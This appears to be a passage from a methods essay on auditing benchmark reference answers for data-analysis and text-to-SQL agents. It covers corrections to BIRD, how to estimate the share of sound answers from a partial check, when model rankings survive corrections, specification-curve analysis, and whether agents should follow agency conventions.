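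Thirteen verdicts changed between the 70% and 77% scores, ten from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. Jin and colleagues also found changes in both directions when they corrected 48 of 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and tested 16 systems before and after. On average, 16.4 answers per system went from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong.

Some of the lost matches had counted as correct only because the system and the benchmark made the same mistake. For one system, three answers failed after Jin and colleagues corrected only the reference query. In two of them, neither the system nor the benchmark's annotators had removed duplicates before counting. Not all the lost matches were shared mistakes, because Jin and colleagues also reworded some questions and had the systems answer them again.

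The 77% also depends on the auditor's judgement. When an agent graded 1,857 analytic options for Gao and Xiao, it rated 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624 (about a third) questionable. If a stricter auditor rejected three of the six defensible answers, the share of sound answers would fall to 74%.

### Checking only some of the answers

Auditors can rarely afford to check everything. Suppose one checks 10 of the 30 mismatches at random and finds three sound answers. The natural estimate is that 9 of the 30 are sound, with a standard error of

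30 × √[0.3 × 0.7 / 10 × (30 − 10) / (30 − 1)] ≈ 3.6

The last fraction accounts for the auditor having seen a third of the mismatches. The exact 95% interval runs from 3 to 17 sound answers among the mismatches. Even if someone has checked all 70 matches and found the three that used a wrong method, the overall share of sound answers could be anywhere from 70% to 84%. Checking 20 mismatches and finding the same proportion of sound answers would halve the standard error.

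Mistakes among the matches are harder to find because they are rarer. An auditor who checked 10 of the 70 matches at random would have a 63% chance of missing all three wrong methods. The engineers who checked 15 accepted columns for Zanoli and colleagues found no mistakes, but finding none in 15 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 18%.

### When a ranking survives correction

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and the order of the models can be right even if all the scores are wrong. Suppose Model A matches 70 references and Model B matches 66. If the audit adds 7 points to both, A stays ahead by 77 to 73. But B may usually choose a different definition from the benchmark's writer, as whole model families sometimes do. If 12 of B's mismatches turn out to be sound and all its matches hold up, B wins by 78 to 77. In general,

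corrected gap = raw gap + (A's correction − B's correction)

A benchmark scores every model against the same reference answers, so if two models give the same answer to a query, correcting its reference changes both scores equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark that includes predicting how a program's running time grows, estimates that treating reference errors as independent for each model would overstate the uncertainty in the gap between two models by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. An auditor who only wants to know which of two models is better can therefore start with the queries on which their answers differ.

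Random errors in reference answers may barely affect a ranking. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, reports a simulation that randomly altered the labels behind its reference answers at the observed error rate. Over 300 repetitions, the rank correlation with the original order stayed above 0.98, where 1 means no change. However, the errors made every model look readier to act, so a stable ranking does not mean that the scores are accurate.

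Jin and colleagues found the rankings much less stable. After their corrections, the 16 systems moved by an average of five places, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32. CHESS rose from seventh to joint first as its score went from 62% to 81%. GSR fell from fourth to thirteenth even though its score improved slightly, because most of the others gained more. With 16 systems and 100 questions, a few answers can move a system several places, so the exact positions mean little, but a few answers can't explain CHESS's 19-point gain.

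The share of faulty references probably explains part of the contrast. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), researchers gradually removed correctly labelled images from two image-recognition tests to raise the share of faulty labels. They concluded that someone who chooses a model by its raw score is more likely to miss the best one when label errors are common. The kind of error also matters, because a reference that contains a common mistake raises the scores of models that make it.

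The ranking can also depend on whether a table or a column counts as one answer. After the corrections, the two agents that Zanoli and colleagues tested passed the same number of tables, though not all the same ones. The agent that had trailed before the corrections matched more individual columns, 1,986 compared with 1,854.

### Can "discretion" excuse any mistake?

The test requires an analysis to follow the question and documentation before the analyst has any discretion. This limits the risk of accepting errors that an analyst has found a way to justify. Del Giudice and Gangestad also insist that researchers justify in detail, with evidence or theory, why they treat options as equivalent.

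Their example shows how much this can exclude. They simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation had a direct effect of 0.20 on depression. Combining 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers gave 1,216 specifications. The median effect across them was 0.01, so an analyst who relied on it would have concluded that there was no effect.

Del Giudice and Gangestad then removed the options they could rule out without looking at the results, such as using a single weak measure of inflammation. This left only 12 specifications, in two sets of six. One set leaves out fatigue because it would be a collider if both inflammation and depression caused it. The estimates in this set ran from 0.14 to 0.16, a little below 0.20, as one would expect with imperfect measures. The other set controls for fatigue, which would isolate the direct effect if inflammation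 causes depression partly through fatigue. Those estimates ran from −0.04 to 0.01.

The stricter standard removed 99% of the specifications but left a real disagreement that the data could not resolve. Del Giudice and Gangestad knew which measures were poor because they had created the data. Analysts of real data will agree less often on what to exclude.

It also helps to judge a choice without knowing what result it gives. Del Giudice and Gangestad assessed a doubtful measure of inflammation by its correlation with the other measures and related variables, never with depression. A benchmark auditor could likewise judge an agent's choices before seeing its answer or the reference answer. The auditor should ask for evidence, such as a passage in the codebook, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any choice. The same standard should apply to published work. In three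 of the ten papers that Gao and Xiao assessed, their agent rated the original researchers' main choice invalid.

The objection is right that a defensible answer can still mislead. Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They considered the original researchers' choices reasonable, but only 37 of 1,728 reasonable specifications supported the finding. Analysts who report one of those 37 have made no error, but their readers should know that the other specifications did not support the finding.

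### Should an agent know the agency's convention?

Another objection, often correct, is that users expect official figures, so an agent that doesn't follow the agency's convention has failed them. Someone who asks for "the poverty rate" almost certainly wants the official one, and an agent that gives the supplemental rate without saying so has answered badly. If the convention is in the documentation, ignoring it is an error under the test.

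The objection is weaker when the convention appears only in a publication that the benchmark withholds. An agent can then follow the convention only by guessing or by remembering the publication from training. Marking a different answer wrong would partly test memory, which LongDA's instructions tell agents not to rely on.

There may also be more than one convention. CDC leads with an age-adjusted hypertension rate, while its statistics center leads with a crude rate. An agent that had learned CDC's convention would fail a question based on the center's report.

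An agent can even lose marks for knowing a convention. Jin and colleagues cite the CDC's rule that a patient's age is the number of complete years since birth, but the formula supplied with some of BIRD's medical questions subtracts the year of birth from the current year. In June 2026, someone born in December 2000 is 25 under the CDC's rule but 26 under the formula. An agent that calculates the correct age instead of following the formula, as instructed, may therefore fail to match the reference answer.

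To test knowledge of conventions, a benchmark's makers can ask for "the rate as the agency publishes it" and name the agency and the report. A different figure would then be an error, even if it were a sound answer to a more general question.
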